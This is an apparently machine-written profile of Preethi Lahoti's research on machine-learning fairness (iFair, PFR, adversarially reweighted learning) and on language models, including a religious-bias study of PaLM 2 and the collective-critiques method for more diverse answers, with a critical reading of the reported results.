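# Preethi Lahoti's research on fairness, demographic representation and language model safety

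## Lahoti's career and the ideas of fairness behind the research

Preethi Lahoti is a computer scientist at Google who works on fairness in machine learning and on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use these predictions to make decisions about people. If the examples reflect prejudice or include few people of some kind, the predictions can be less accurate or harsher for some groups than for others. Fairness researchers try to define this problem precisely and build models that avoid it.

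In doctoral work at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, Lahoti and co-authors developed four methods. iFair and PFR transform people's records before a model trains on them. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) aims to improve a model for the group it serves worst, without a record of who belongs to which group. The Risk Advisor predicts where a trained model is likely to make mistakes. At Google, Lahoti has co-written work on language models. It includes collective-critiques and self-voting, a method that gets a model to name a wider range of people in its answers, and AART, which generates test questions meant to provoke harmful output.

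### From Microsoft to Google

Lahoti studied computer science at Osmania University in India and spent three years as a software engineer at Microsoft India, working on areas from data mining to search technology, according to Lahoti's own page. Lahoti then earned a master's degree in machine learning at Aalto University in Finland. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis, *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning* (2021), Lahoti thanks Aris Gionis, a long-time mentor, for the introduction to fairness as a research topic. Lahoti also credits Alessandra Sala, a mentor during an internship at Bell Labs in Dublin, with a pivotal part in the decision to pursue a doctorate.

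Gerhard Weikum and Krishna Gummadi jointly supervised that doctorate. The *Preethi Lahoti* page of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) lists Lahoti as an external co-advised student who went on to Google. Before that, Lahoti interned at Google Brain in Mountain View and, in the summer of 2021, at the People + AI Research group (PAIR) in Zurich. Part of the work on ARL was done during a Google internship. According to a footnote in the thesis, Lahoti co-wrote the proposal, designed the model, and was the main author and sole developer.

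Lahoti submitted the thesis in November 2021 and defended it at Saarland University on 20 May 2022. Besides the two supervisors, the reviewers were Moritz Hardt, who had co-written one of the field's standard definitions of group fairness, and Solon Barocas, who had co-written work on how data-driven decisions can discriminate. Lahoti had already joined Google Research in Zurich as a research scientist in April 2022. WiNLP (2023), a workshop on natural language processing, listed Lahoti's unit as Google's Responsible AI and Human Centered Technologies organisation.

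After the move, Lahoti's work shifted from models that sort people to models that generate text. When Google announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023, Lahoti reported being a core contributor to its "AI safety modeling". When Gemini came out in December 2023, Lahoti pointed readers to the technical report for details of the team's safety instruction tuning, which means further training on examples of how to respond safely. Lahoti did not specify individual tasks in either statement. Google's report on a later model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists Lahoti among a very large number of contributors, also without specifying a role.

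That list shows Lahoti working on Gemini up to about July 2025. In June 2026, Google Research's page *Preethi Lahoti* still listed Lahoti's publications but no job title. In May 2026, *Preethi Lahoti* on The Org, a third-party directory of company staff, listed Lahoti as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. The directory is the only source here for that title and the move to DeepMind.

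### Four ideas of fairness in one hiring decision

Most of Lahoti's research starts from a choice between definitions of fairness, and the definitions conflict in quite ordinary cases. Suppose ten men and ten women apply to a firm, and a model decides whom to invite for interview. Six of the men and four of the women could do the job. Sex is here a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which the decision should not depend. The firm can choose between three models:

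| Model | Men invited | Women invited | Correct decisions, men | Correct decisions, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 suitable | 2 suitable | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 4 suitable | 2 suitable, 2 unsuitable | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 3 suitable | 2 suitable | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Group fairness requires that some statistic be equal across demographic groups. Its most common form, statistical parity, looks at acceptance rates. If $\hat{Y}=1$ stands for an invitation and $S$ for the group, the requirement is

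$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0).$$

Only model B passes, with four men and four women invited. A looser version, drawn from an American legal rule of thumb, counts a model as unfair when one group's acceptance rate is 80% of the other's or less. Models A and C fail that too, at 33% and 67%. But B rejects two capable women and invites two who cannot do the job. Statistical parity takes no account of suitability, a common criticism that Lahoti repeats in the thesis. Even a model that made no mistakes would fail the parity test here, because it would invite six men and four women.

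Equal odds, the definition that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, compares error rates instead. It requires that suitable applicants face the same risk of rejection in each group, and that unsuitable applicants have the same chance of an invitation. Model C meets this condition because it rejects half the suitable people in both groups and invites nobody unsuitable. But this equality helps no one, because C reaches it by rejecting three suitable men while the women fare exactly as they do under model A.

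Max-min fairness avoids that outcome. It aims to make the worst-served group as well served as possible, even if gaps between groups remain. The worst-served group gets eight correct decisions out of ten under A, six under B and seven under C, so by this measure the firm should pick A. The thesis adopts this aim for ARL because a model can meet a demand for parity by getting worse for the group it serves best. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. However, max-min fairness can favour a model that many people would call discriminatory, since A invites every capable man but only half the capable women. The result also depends on the choice of measure. If the firm had counted the share of capable people invited, the worst-served group would stand at one half under all three models, and max-min fairness would give no reason to choose one over another.

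Individual fairness does without groups. It requires that people who are similar for the task at hand be treated similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed it in 2012, wrote the condition as

$$D(M(x_i), M(x_j)) \le d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $d$ measures how different two applicants are for the purposes of the job, $M$ gives each applicant's chances of each outcome, and $D$ measures how far apart those chances are. Two applicants' chances may differ by no more than the applicants do. Suppose all ten suitable people have practically the same qualifications. Model A then fails, because it rejects two women while choosing equally qualified applicants. Model C passes if it draws names by lot, since every suitable applicant has the same chance. If Model C instead fills the places with whoever lives nearest the office, the error rates stay the same, so equal odds still holds, but individual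 fairness fails.

Somebody has to specify $d$, the measure of how similar any two applicants are. In the thesis, Lahoti calls this the hardest part of the approach and the reason it has had less attention than group fairness. A test score can be a poor substitute, because two equally able students may report quite different scores. Lahoti's example is the SAT, an American college admissions test. Applicants can retake it and report only their best result, but each attempt and each hour of tutoring costs money.

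Group fairness is harder to ensure when there is more than one protected attribute. A model can treat men and women alike, and black and white applicants alike, while treating black women badly. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical because, according to the thesis, six attributes with four values each produce about ten million subgroups.

These definitions carry over to language models when the model makes a yes-or-no decision. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2 whether online comments were toxic and counted how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones. It made this error 1.89 times as often for the Muslim group as for the Christian group, and 1.48 times as often for the Jewish group as for the Christian group. When the team trained a separate classifier on the model's internal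 activations, the ratios rose to 2.24 and 1.71.

The team tried three prompts telling the model to be fair, the most specific of which named the group concerned, but the error rates for the Muslim and Jewish groups stayed about 40% above the Christian rate. The prompts may have failed because the model processes one comment at a time, while group fairness is a property of thousands of decisions taken together. Mathematical corrections did better. One adds a penalty during training for treating the groups' harmless comments differently, and another trains a small second model to adjust the first one's outputs. Both narrowed the gap without a severe loss of AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The experiment covers one dataset and one family of models, now superseded, so the exact ratios may not hold for current systems.

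### The thesis and its four questions

Lahoti argues in her thesis that, as papers on fairness multiplied, there was "a growing disconnect" between their methods and what practitioners needed. The methods rely on assumptions that fail outside the laboratory. Methods for group fairness usually require each person's protected attributes. American lending rules, for instance, generally forbid creditors to ask about race, religion or sex, except where they need the answer to test compliance with fair lending law. Methods for individual fairness require a measure of similarity between people that nobody has. Nearly all methods assume that the people a model is used on resemble the people in its training data.

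Lahoti follows a model from the framing of the problem to monitoring after release and finds that unfairness can enter at every stage. During evaluation, an average can hide a bad result for one group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face analysis systems with about 90% accuracy overall were as much as 34% less accurate for dark-skinned women. After release, conditions can change. For example, models that detected pneumonia well in one hospital's X-rays did markedly worse on another's. Such models often fail without warning, giving wrong answers with high confidence, and a fairness constraint imposed during training does not prevent this.

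Four research questions come out of this:

1. Can a model be fair to groups when nobody knows who belongs to them, either in training or in use? ARL is the proposed answer.
2. Can a data representation, a transformed version of a person's record, keep what a task needs, drop what reveals protected attributes, and so reduce unfairness to individuals? This is the aim of iFair.
3. Can individual fairness work without a numerical measure of similarity, using people's judgements about which individuals deserve like treatment? PFR builds on such judgements.
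4. Can a system predict when a deployed model will fail, and identify the kind of uncertainty responsible, so that someone can act on it? That is the task of the Risk Advisor.

The third question is partly a criticism of the second. iFair still measures similarity from the attributes in the data. Lahoti acknowledges in the thesis that this falls short of what Dwork and colleagues intended, since two people can be equally suited to a job and have very different records. PFR avoids the problem by using simpler human judgements, but it depends on having someone whose judgement can be trusted.

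It is less certain how far the four methods close the gap with practice. Lahoti concludes in the thesis that they are viable in practice, based on experiments with real-world and synthetic datasets. Data on past loans or court cases is a reasonable start, but it cannot show whether a bank would adopt the method or how that would affect applicants. Lahoti does raise one version of this concern. A lender only learns whether the people it lends to repay, so its current model shapes the data used to train the next one.

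### From fairness to a wider idea of safety

On her page, Lahoti describes a research vision that covers more than fairness. She wants to build machine learning systems that are "reliable, robust, equitable and work for everyone", and to detect, prevent and reduce undesirable behaviour in models. Her goals include trust and safety.

Lahoti sat on a WiNLP panel on misinformation in generative AI at the workshop in Singapore on 6 December 2023, with Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, and Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student at Cambridge. Lahoti appears to have published no position on AI timelines, catastrophic risk or AI regulation.

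On 26 July 2024 Lahoti helped to run a workshop in Vienna on the Next Generation of AI Safety, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. ICML lists eight co-organisers: Ahmad Beirami, Alex Beutel, Beyza Ermis, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Ian Kivlichan, Aleksander Madry, Shibani Santurkar and Adina Williams. Beutel had co-written the ARL paper, and Hashimoto had led the earlier work that ARL was designed to outperform. ML Anthology's *Lahoti, Preethi* lists Beirami as a co-author of both the PaLM 2 study and FRAPPÉ, a 2024 method for correcting a finished model's outputs.

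The organisers wanted to bring together researchers from universities and companies who were working on the safety of AI systems as they are actually deployed, and to look ahead to problems that were only starting to appear. They chose five trends:

- **Agentic AI.** As systems act with more autonomy, how can developers make sure that they respect privacy and follow safety rules, and that attackers do not exploit them?
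- **Multimodal systems.** Models that handle images, audio and video raise problems of inappropriate content, privacy, bias and misinformation.
- **Personalised interactions.** A conversational agent that adapts to its user may leak private data or create an echo chamber.
- **Sensitive applications.** In law, medicine and mental health, people may rely too heavily on a system whose errors could be catastrophic.
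- **Dangerous capabilities.** A knowledgeable model could help someone to make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and safeguards against this should still leave room for useful research.

Bias appears by name only once in the description, under multimodal systems. Fairness, the whole subject of Lahoti's thesis three years earlier, is one concern among many here. But the description is the joint work of nine people, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them considered most urgent. It is closest to Lahoti's own work in the remedies it proposes. The organisers called for new techniques in synthetic data generation, content moderation and model training, and AART uses synthetic data to test for harmful output.

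The organisers planned four invited talks, with oral and poster sessions between them, according to their site for ICML (2024). Joelle Pineau, known for work on reinforcement learning, gave one of the talks, according to ICML's *Invited Talk* (2024). ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* lists dozens of papers in the programme. Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and two colleagues wrote one, and Tong Mu, John Schulman, Lilian Weng and colleagues, including the organisers Kivlichan and Beutel, wrote another. Madry and Williams also had papers in the programme, but Lahoti did not.

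## Fair data representations and fairness without demographic data

Deleting race or sex from people's records does not stop a model from discriminating, because other attributes, such as postcode, can reveal them. iFair and PFR therefore rewrite the whole record before a model trains on it. ARL instead changes how much each record counts during training.

### iFair: each person as a blend of prototypes

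In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) show that a ranking can satisfy group fairness and still treat similar people very differently. Their example is a January 2017 search for "Brand Strategist" on the German job site Xing. The top ten results had an acceptable balance of men and women, but a man with scores of 139 for work experience and 25 for education ranked fifth, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth.

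iFair describes each person as a blend of a few typical profiles, called prototypes. The team tried 10, 20 and 30 of them. If $x_i$ is a person's record, $v_k$ a prototype and $d$ a measure of distance, the person's share of that prototype is

$$u_{ik}=\frac{\exp(-d(x_i,v_k))}{\sum_j \exp(-d(x_i,v_j))}.$$

The nearest prototypes get the largest shares, and a person's shares add up to one. The new record is the weighted mix $\tilde{x}_i=\sum_k u_{ik}v_k$. Suppose three prototypes have 2, 10 and 20 years of experience, and an applicant's shares are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The applicant's new record has 11.2 years of experience. The same shares blend every other attribute, including sex. If $d$ gives sex almost no weight, a man and a woman with similar qualifications get similar shares and nearly the same new record.

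Training looks for the prototypes, and the weight of each attribute in $d$, that minimise

$$L=\lambda\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\tilde{x}_{ij})^2+\mu\sum_{i,j}\big(d(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{x}_j)-d(x_i^*,x_j^*)\big)^2,$$

where $x^*$ is a record without its protected attributes. The $\lambda$ term is the reconstruction error, the information lost in the blending. The $\mu$ term penalises iFair for moving two people closer together or further apart than their non-protected attributes warrant. Neither term refers to the decision that the data will serve, so the same new records can feed a lending model or a ranking of job candidates.

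The team measured individual fairness as consistency, which compares each person's prediction with those of the ten people most like them on non-protected attributes. A score of 1 means every person's prediction matches those of their ten neighbours. The tests used criminal records from COMPAS, incomes from the US census and German credit records. The table compares a model trained on the original data with one trained on iFair's records, tuned to balance consistency and AUC.

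| Dataset | Consistency | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.84 to 0.89 (+6%) | 0.66 to 0.59 (−10%) | 0.65 to 0.58 |
| Census | 0.90 to 0.93 (+3.3%) | 0.84 to 0.78 (−7%) | 0.77 to 0.65 |
| Credit | 0.78 to 0.85 (+9%) | 0.74 to 0.73 (−1.3%) | 0.66 to 0.59 |

The percentages are relative to the original scores. Accuracy alone understates the loss in performance on the credit data, because about 70% of the people in that dataset have the same outcome, so a model can score about 0.7 by giving everyone the same answer. Doing so raises consistency but not AUC, which fell by 0.07. When the team tuned iFair for consistency alone on the census data, consistency reached 0.99 with an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

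The main comparison was with LFR, a 2013 method by Richard Zemel and colleagues that also learns prototypes but aims for statistical parity as well. Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair is significantly fairer to individuals at equal or better utility. Their results support this only in part. On COMPAS the two methods performed almost equally. On the census data LFR had a consistency of 0.92 against iFair's 0.93, and a much higher AUC, 0.76 against 0.65. iFair was clearly more consistent only on Credit, where its AUC was again lower.

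iFair did better at hiding protected attributes. The team trained a classifier to guess them from the new records, and it did much worse than a classifier working from records with the protected column simply deleted.

The weak point of iFair is $d$, because someone has to decide in advance which attributes are protected, and iFair treats differences in all the others as potentially legitimate. A postcode that is closely correlated with race can therefore still count towards how different two people are. Training can adjust the weights, but without any information about which differences ought to matter.

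iFair also gives no guarantee to any one person. Its loss adds up distortions over all pairs, so a low total can hide a few pairs that it treats badly. A certificate of individual fairness would have to prove, for a given person, that nobody similar could get a different decision. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) moves towards the worst case by training for robustness and measuring how large an "unfair area" each classifier has. Its method did well on all the datasets tested, apart from one robustness measure on the census data. These are still measurements on particular datasets, which is less than a certificate.

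### PFR: building on judgements about pairs of people

Successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. An experienced recruiter may know that two candidates from these fields are equally strong without being able to write down a formula for comparing them. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) designed PFR, the method in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, to use this kind of knowledge. Experts only need to identify which people are equally deserving, and PFR links each such pair in a fairness graph.

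Experts can judge pairs of people directly or sort people into classes, such as one to five stars. If they cannot fairly compare people across groups, they can rank each group separately. PFR then links people who rank at the same level within their own groups, for example the top tenth of each. This avoids asking a possibly prejudiced judge to compare a black applicant with a white one, but it assumes that the top tenths of both groups are equally deserving.

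PFR gives each person a new, shorter record $z_i$ by minimising

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{i,j}\|z_i-z_j\|^2\,W^X_{ij}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\|z_i-z_j\|^2\,W^F_{ij}.$$

$W^X_{ij}$ is positive when two people are close neighbours in the original data, excluding protected attributes. $W^F_{ij}$ is 1 when the fairness graph links them and 0 otherwise. Both sums penalise placing such pairs far apart, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the experts' judgements get relative to the data. A constraint stops PFR from putting everyone at the same point. The new record is a linear function of the old one, $z_i=V^Tx_i$, so a standard eigenvector calculation finds $V$. Once $V$ is known, PFR can transform a new applicant's record without more expert judgements.

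The main test with real human judgements used data on 1,993 US communities to predict which were violent. The team collected residents' star ratings of crime and safety for about 1,500 of them and linked communities in the same rating class. PFR was the only method that made predictions for linked communities more consistent, although the team had given the other methods the same ratings as extra data. Consistency was 68% with all the ratings and 59% with ratings for only 10% of the training data. PFR lowered AUC and made predictions less consistent for communities with similar statistics, because residents' ratings often didn't match the official data on which places were alike.

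Lahoti and colleagues also report that error rates and rates of positive predictions are each nearly equal between mostly white communities and the rest. These results are hard to reconcile, because 35% of the mostly white communities are labeled violent in the data, compared with 86% of the others. Suppose a model caught 75% of the violent communities in each group and wrongly flagged 25% of the peaceful ones. Its error rates would be equal across the groups, but it would flag 43% of the mostly white communities and 68% of the others. The differences in error rates and in positive predictions can both be close to zero only if the model's yes-or-no predictions barely separate violent from peaceful communities.

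The COMPAS test used no new human judgements, although the paper's abstract lists COMPAS among the datasets that have them. The team ranked black defendants and all others separately by their risk scores from the commercial COMPAS system, then built a graph linking people at the same level in the two rankings. PFR was about as consistent as its rivals and did better on group fairness. Some of that improvement comes from how the team built the graph, because it links the two groups regardless of their true risk.

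Lahoti and colleagues assumed a high degree of consensus among judges, and they expect PFR to do no better than other methods without it. Obtaining such judgements is a separate research problem. Lahoti's thesis lists a 2019 workshop paper, written with Hanchen Wang and others, on learning a fairness measure for COMPAS with human supervision.

### ARL: a learner and an adversary

iFair and PFR both need to know which attributes are protected. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, drop that requirement and pursue max-min fairness with race and sex absent from the data.

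ARL trains two models in turn. The learner makes the actual predictions, such as whether someone will pass an exam. The adversary sees each person's non-protected attributes and correct label, and gives that person a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1. It tries to give high scores where the learner makes large errors. ARL turns the scores into weights:

$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\cdot\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j},$$

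where $n$ is the number of people. With four people and scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the scores add up to 1. The first three people get a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and the fourth gets 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. The learner then trains to reduce the weighted error, so a mistake on the fourth person costs it 2.7 times as much as the same mistake on any of the others. The adversary looks for the learner's new weak spots, and the cycle repeats.

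The 1 in the formula keeps every example in training. Dividing by the total keeps the average weight at 2. Otherwise, the adversary could increase the weighted error without limit just by raising every score.

ARL's closest predecessor was distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which Hashimoto and colleagues applied to fairness in 2018. DRO protects every possible set of people above a chosen minimum size, in effect by giving more weight to whoever has the largest errors. Wrong labels in the training data also produce large errors, so DRO can end up fitting noise. ARL's adversary does not receive the error as an input. It has to predict where errors occur from patterns in attributes and labels, and randomly scattered labelling mistakes have no such pattern. Lahoti and colleagues call the errors it can find "computationally identifiable".

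This protection has limits. A more flexible adversary can pick out finer regions but may also start fitting outliers, and a simple linear one worked best in the experiments. When the team deliberately corrupted labels in the Adult dataset, both ARL and DRO got worse as noise increased. They performed almost equally until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which DRO's performance fell sharply.

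### What ARL achieved on three datasets

The team used three datasets that are common in fairness research:

- **Adult** holds 40,701 records from the US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.
- **LSAC** holds 27,479 records of law students. The task is to predict whether they pass the bar exam.
- **COMPAS** holds 7,215 criminal records. The task is to predict re-arrest within two years.

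The team used race and sex only to score the finished models. The table shows AUC for the worst-served group, averaged over ten runs. Unlike the other methods, MinDiff trains with group labels to narrow the gap in error rates.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, tuned for AUC | ARL | MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.835 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
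| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.645 |

ARL did better than ordinary training on Adult and LSAC but worse on COMPAS. The fall of 0.016 on COMPAS is twice the gain on LSAC, yet Lahoti and colleagues count the LSAC result as an improvement and describe the COMPAS result as no notable difference. The ten runs differed in the models' starting values, so they give little idea of how much the results would change with a different sample of people.

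MinDiff beat ARL on LSAC and also had a slightly higher overall AUC there (0.826 against 0.823), so group labels can still be useful. But MinDiff did worse than ordinary training on the other two datasets, which supports the team's argument that narrowing a gap can leave the worst-served group no better off. ARL's win over DRO is less impressive than it looks, because DRO did far worse than ordinary training on LSAC and COMPAS. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) asked for a comparison on data where DRO works well.

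Lahoti and colleagues give two explanations for ARL's results on COMPAS. The labels are noisy, so ARL may give extra weight to people whom the learner only appears to misclassify. ARL also needs the remaining attributes to contain some information about group membership. A simple model predicting race from attributes and labels was 61% accurate on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC.

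Those accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem, because most people in Adult and LSAC are white. A model could score highly by guessing "white" every time, and the paper gives no such baseline. Giving the adversary race, sex and the label instead of the other attributes is a better test. The worst group's AUC then rose to 0.681 on COMPAS, above its value under ordinary training, but hardly changed on Adult. This is consistent with the idea that ARL could not find the relevant groups in COMPAS by itself.

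The reviewers were not satisfied on this point. One was surprised that race was hard to identify in criminal justice data, where prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased, and worried that ARL could also miss important groups in many other applications. The NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance but called a clear explanation critically important. In the published version, the team states in a footnote that it did not formally study the question and believes the demographic signals are too weak.

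It is also unclear how much of ARL's success on Adult came from finding groups. Only 23% of the people in that dataset earn more than $50,000, and ARL gave high weights to these people even when the learner had classified them correctly. Lahoti and colleagues call this an interesting side effect, but it may account for much of the gain. When they reweighted people by race and sex alone, AUC for black women was 0.883. Adding income class to the reweighting raised it to 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942. Correcting the shortage of high earners is useful, but more ordinary than discovering hidden groups.

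### Replication, rivals and the problem of checking

A group of programmers rebuilt ARL in different software to reproduce the results and extend the method to images of handwritten characters. TomFrederik's *Reproducibility Project* provides the code, the data and a notebook of results, but the project's description leaves out whether the original findings were reproduced.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys later attempts to fix ARL's weaknesses. It cites Chakrabarti's objection that ARL may lose track of some groups because patterns of unfairness change during training and between datasets. Chakrabarti's alternative, Sure, divides people into regions according to the model's internal representation of them. It gives extra weight to a region only if the error rate there is too high to be plausibly due to chance, and that weight also goes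 to people in the region whom the model classified correctly. If no region qualifies, training continues without reweighting. This should reduce the risk of responding to noise, but like ARL, Sure cannot guarantee fairness for any specific demographic group.

Other competing methods change the goal or the training signal. Blind Pareto Fairness is designed to help the worst-off group above a minimum size without needlessly harming the rest. FairKD trains a "teacher" model that overfits the data, then trains a second model on the teacher's graded predictions instead of the original yes-or-no labels. Wang and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether helping the worst-served group also narrows the gaps between groups.

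*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) still uses DRO, combining it with a model made up of several specialised parts. Putting more emphasis on the worst case generally helped the worst-served group, with little change in overall error, though the benefit soon levelled off. This pattern broadly held across different ways of grouping people in the evaluation. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) repeats the older objection that DRO's worst case can come from corrupted data unrelated to demographics. Its own method, STABLE, tests how a model's performance changes with the mix of groups, so it requires knowing who belongs to which group.

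ARL remains a reference point in this field, but the evidence does not support using it by default. It has a reasonable chance of helping when the labels are reliable and the groups at risk can be clearly distinguished in the data. A company without demographic records cannot easily tell whether either condition holds. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that such a company also cannot measure whether ARL helped.

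Even with complete demographic data, a single worst-group score can mislead. On Adult, ARL raised AUC for black women from 0.875 to 0.942, after which white men were the worst-served group, at 0.881. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) compared repeated audits of ordinary models on US census data. The worst-served combination of race and sex changed in about 58% of the matched comparisons, although only the random seed differed between runs. An audit should therefore report which group is worst served and how stable that finding is.

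Tomar also found support for ARL's choice of max-min fairness over parity. Adjusting decision thresholds to meet equal odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served group, so the model moved towards equality mainly by becoming less accurate for everyone.

Lahoti's later work on language model decisions relied on group labels. The PaLM 2 study with Atwood and colleagues started from comments whose religious group was known, and the training penalty that narrowed the gaps depended on that information.

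## Getting language models to name a wider range of people

iFair, PFR and ARL deal with models that make decisions about people. A chatbot makes few such decisions, but its answers do determine who gets mentioned. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for a few CEOs to follow. Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, suggested Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs. Each is a defensible choice, but all three are white men, and nothing in the question called for that.

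Lahoti and colleagues studied which groups language models mention at all, whereas most earlier research on bias in these models had looked at how they portray groups, for instance through stereotypes or abuse. They argue that when a request is vague, a model relies on unstated assumptions and may leave some groups out of its answers. Search engines can deal with a similar problem by reordering their results, but a chatbot writes a single answer, so the variety has to be in that answer.

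### Five critiques, five rewrites and a vote

The team found that Flan-PaLM could point out the lack of variety in its own answers when asked. Collective-critiques and self-voting (CCSV) makes use of this ability through prompts alone, without further training:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. A new prompt shows the model its answer and asks how it lacks diversity and how to improve it. Because language models choose words partly at random, the same prompt can produce different critiques. CCSV collects five.
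3. The next prompt lists all the critiques and asks for a rewrite that addresses them. CCSV again collects five versions.
4. The last prompt shows the model these drafts and asks which is most diverse and which best answers the question. The draft with the most votes becomes the final answer.

The cycle can repeat, but the main results come from a single round.

In the paper's worked example, the prompt is "Name some ceos that inspire you" and the first answer is Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Two of the five critiques are that the list is too short. The others are that it lacks women, people of colour and CEOs from other continents. The winning draft keeps the two original names and adds eight more. Two are women, Mary Barra and Ginni Rometty, and two are men born in India, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. The other four are men, including Tim Cook and Jeff Bezos. All ten people became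 known for their work at American companies.

The method most similar to CCSV is Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise its own answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, rewrite the answer, then repeat with another draw, so that it followed one critique at a time. Handwritten examples in the prompt kept it from confusing critiques with rewrites. The researchers then trained the model on the rewrites, followed by reinforcement learning in which an AI model judged which of two answers was less harmful.

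Lahoti and colleagues used only the prompting stage of Constitutional AI in their comparison. They wrote five examples about diversity and added "non-diverse" to a list of seven other faults for the model to look for, including "toxic" and "illegal". Their results are therefore little evidence of how well Constitutional AI works as Anthropic used it. The comparison also favours CCSV somewhat, because CCSV's critique prompt covers only diversity.

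### Entropy and max-gap

The team scored each answer in two ways. If $p_a$ is the share of the people in an answer who belong to group $a$, then

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a, \qquad \text{max-gap} = \max_a p_a - \min_a p_a.$$

Entropy measures, in bits, how hard it is to guess the group of a person picked at random from the list. Max-gap compares only the largest and smallest groups. The team used three gender categories: male, female and other.

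| People in the answer | Entropy | Max-gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 men | 0 | 1 |
| 8 men, 2 women (the CEO list) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2 men, 1 woman | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 man, 1 woman | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 man, 1 woman, 1 other | 1.58 | 0 |

A list split evenly between men and women still has a gap of 0.5, because the "other" category is empty. The gap would be zero only if a third of the people on every list were neither male nor female, so zero is not a sensible target.

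Entropy also tends to rise with the length of the list. If a fifth of the CEOs that a model might name are women and it picks at random, lists of two would average 0.32 bits and lists of ten 0.64. Neither score corrects for this. CCSV's critiques can ask for longer lists, so some of its improvement may come from length.

### What the tests on Flan-PaLM found

In the main test, the team asked for people in 105 professions, from archaeologists to YouTubers. Software identified the people in each answer and took their gender and ethnicity from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things. The team compared prompts with no worked examples (zero-shot) to prompts with five (five-shot).

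The last column of the table shows ethnicity entropy divided by the share of prompts that produced any names, a calculation that is not in the paper.

| Method | Ethnicity entropy | Gender entropy | Prompts that produced names | Ethnicity entropy when there were names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt (baseline) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 26% | 0.15 |
| Ordinary prompt plus a request for diversity | 0.10 | 0.03 | 24% | 0.42 |
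| Standard five-shot | 0.77 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.96 |
| Five-shot Constitutional AI | 0.38 | 0.23 | 56% | 0.68 |
| Zero-shot CCSV | 0.76 | 0.33 | 93% | 0.82 |
| Five-shot CCSV | 1.08 | 0.49 | 96% | 1.13 |

The adjustment matters because the team gave the worst possible scores, zero entropy and a gap of 1, to any answer that named nobody, such as a plain "Yes" to "Can you name a few CEOs?" About three quarters of the baseline's answers named nobody. The baseline still scores only 0.15 after the adjustment, so the answers that did name people lacked variety. CCSV's gain also came from more than naming people more often. If the baseline had named people for 93% of prompts with no change in variety, it would have scored only 0.14.

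Other claims are less well supported. Lahoti and colleagues write that zero-shot CCSV outperforms every five-shot method they compared it with, but standard five-shot prompting scored slightly higher on ethnicity entropy, and its lead grows to 0.96 against 0.82 among answers with names. They also report that asking for diversity brought no improvement, but the adjusted figure rises from 0.15 to 0.42. The text also swaps two results from the paper's table, giving CCSV's gains as 0.72 for gender and 0.31 for ethnicity.

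The fairest test of the new steps compares five-shot CCSV with the Constitutional AI version, because both use the same handwritten examples. Collecting several critiques and drafts, then voting, raised ethnicity entropy from 0.38 to 1.08. When the team added these steps one at a time, pooling the critiques produced the largest gain and voting a smaller one. The advantage over following a single critique shrank in a second round. Bai and colleagues had found that, for large models, writing a critique first was barely better than rewriting straight away. Pooled critiques may help more because each one can cover a different missing group.

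Gender diversity was harder to increase than ethnic diversity. Zero-shot CCSV had an average gender gap of 0.89, or about 0.88 excluding answers that named nobody. If the remaining lists contained few people labelled "other", about 88% of the people on an average list were the same gender.

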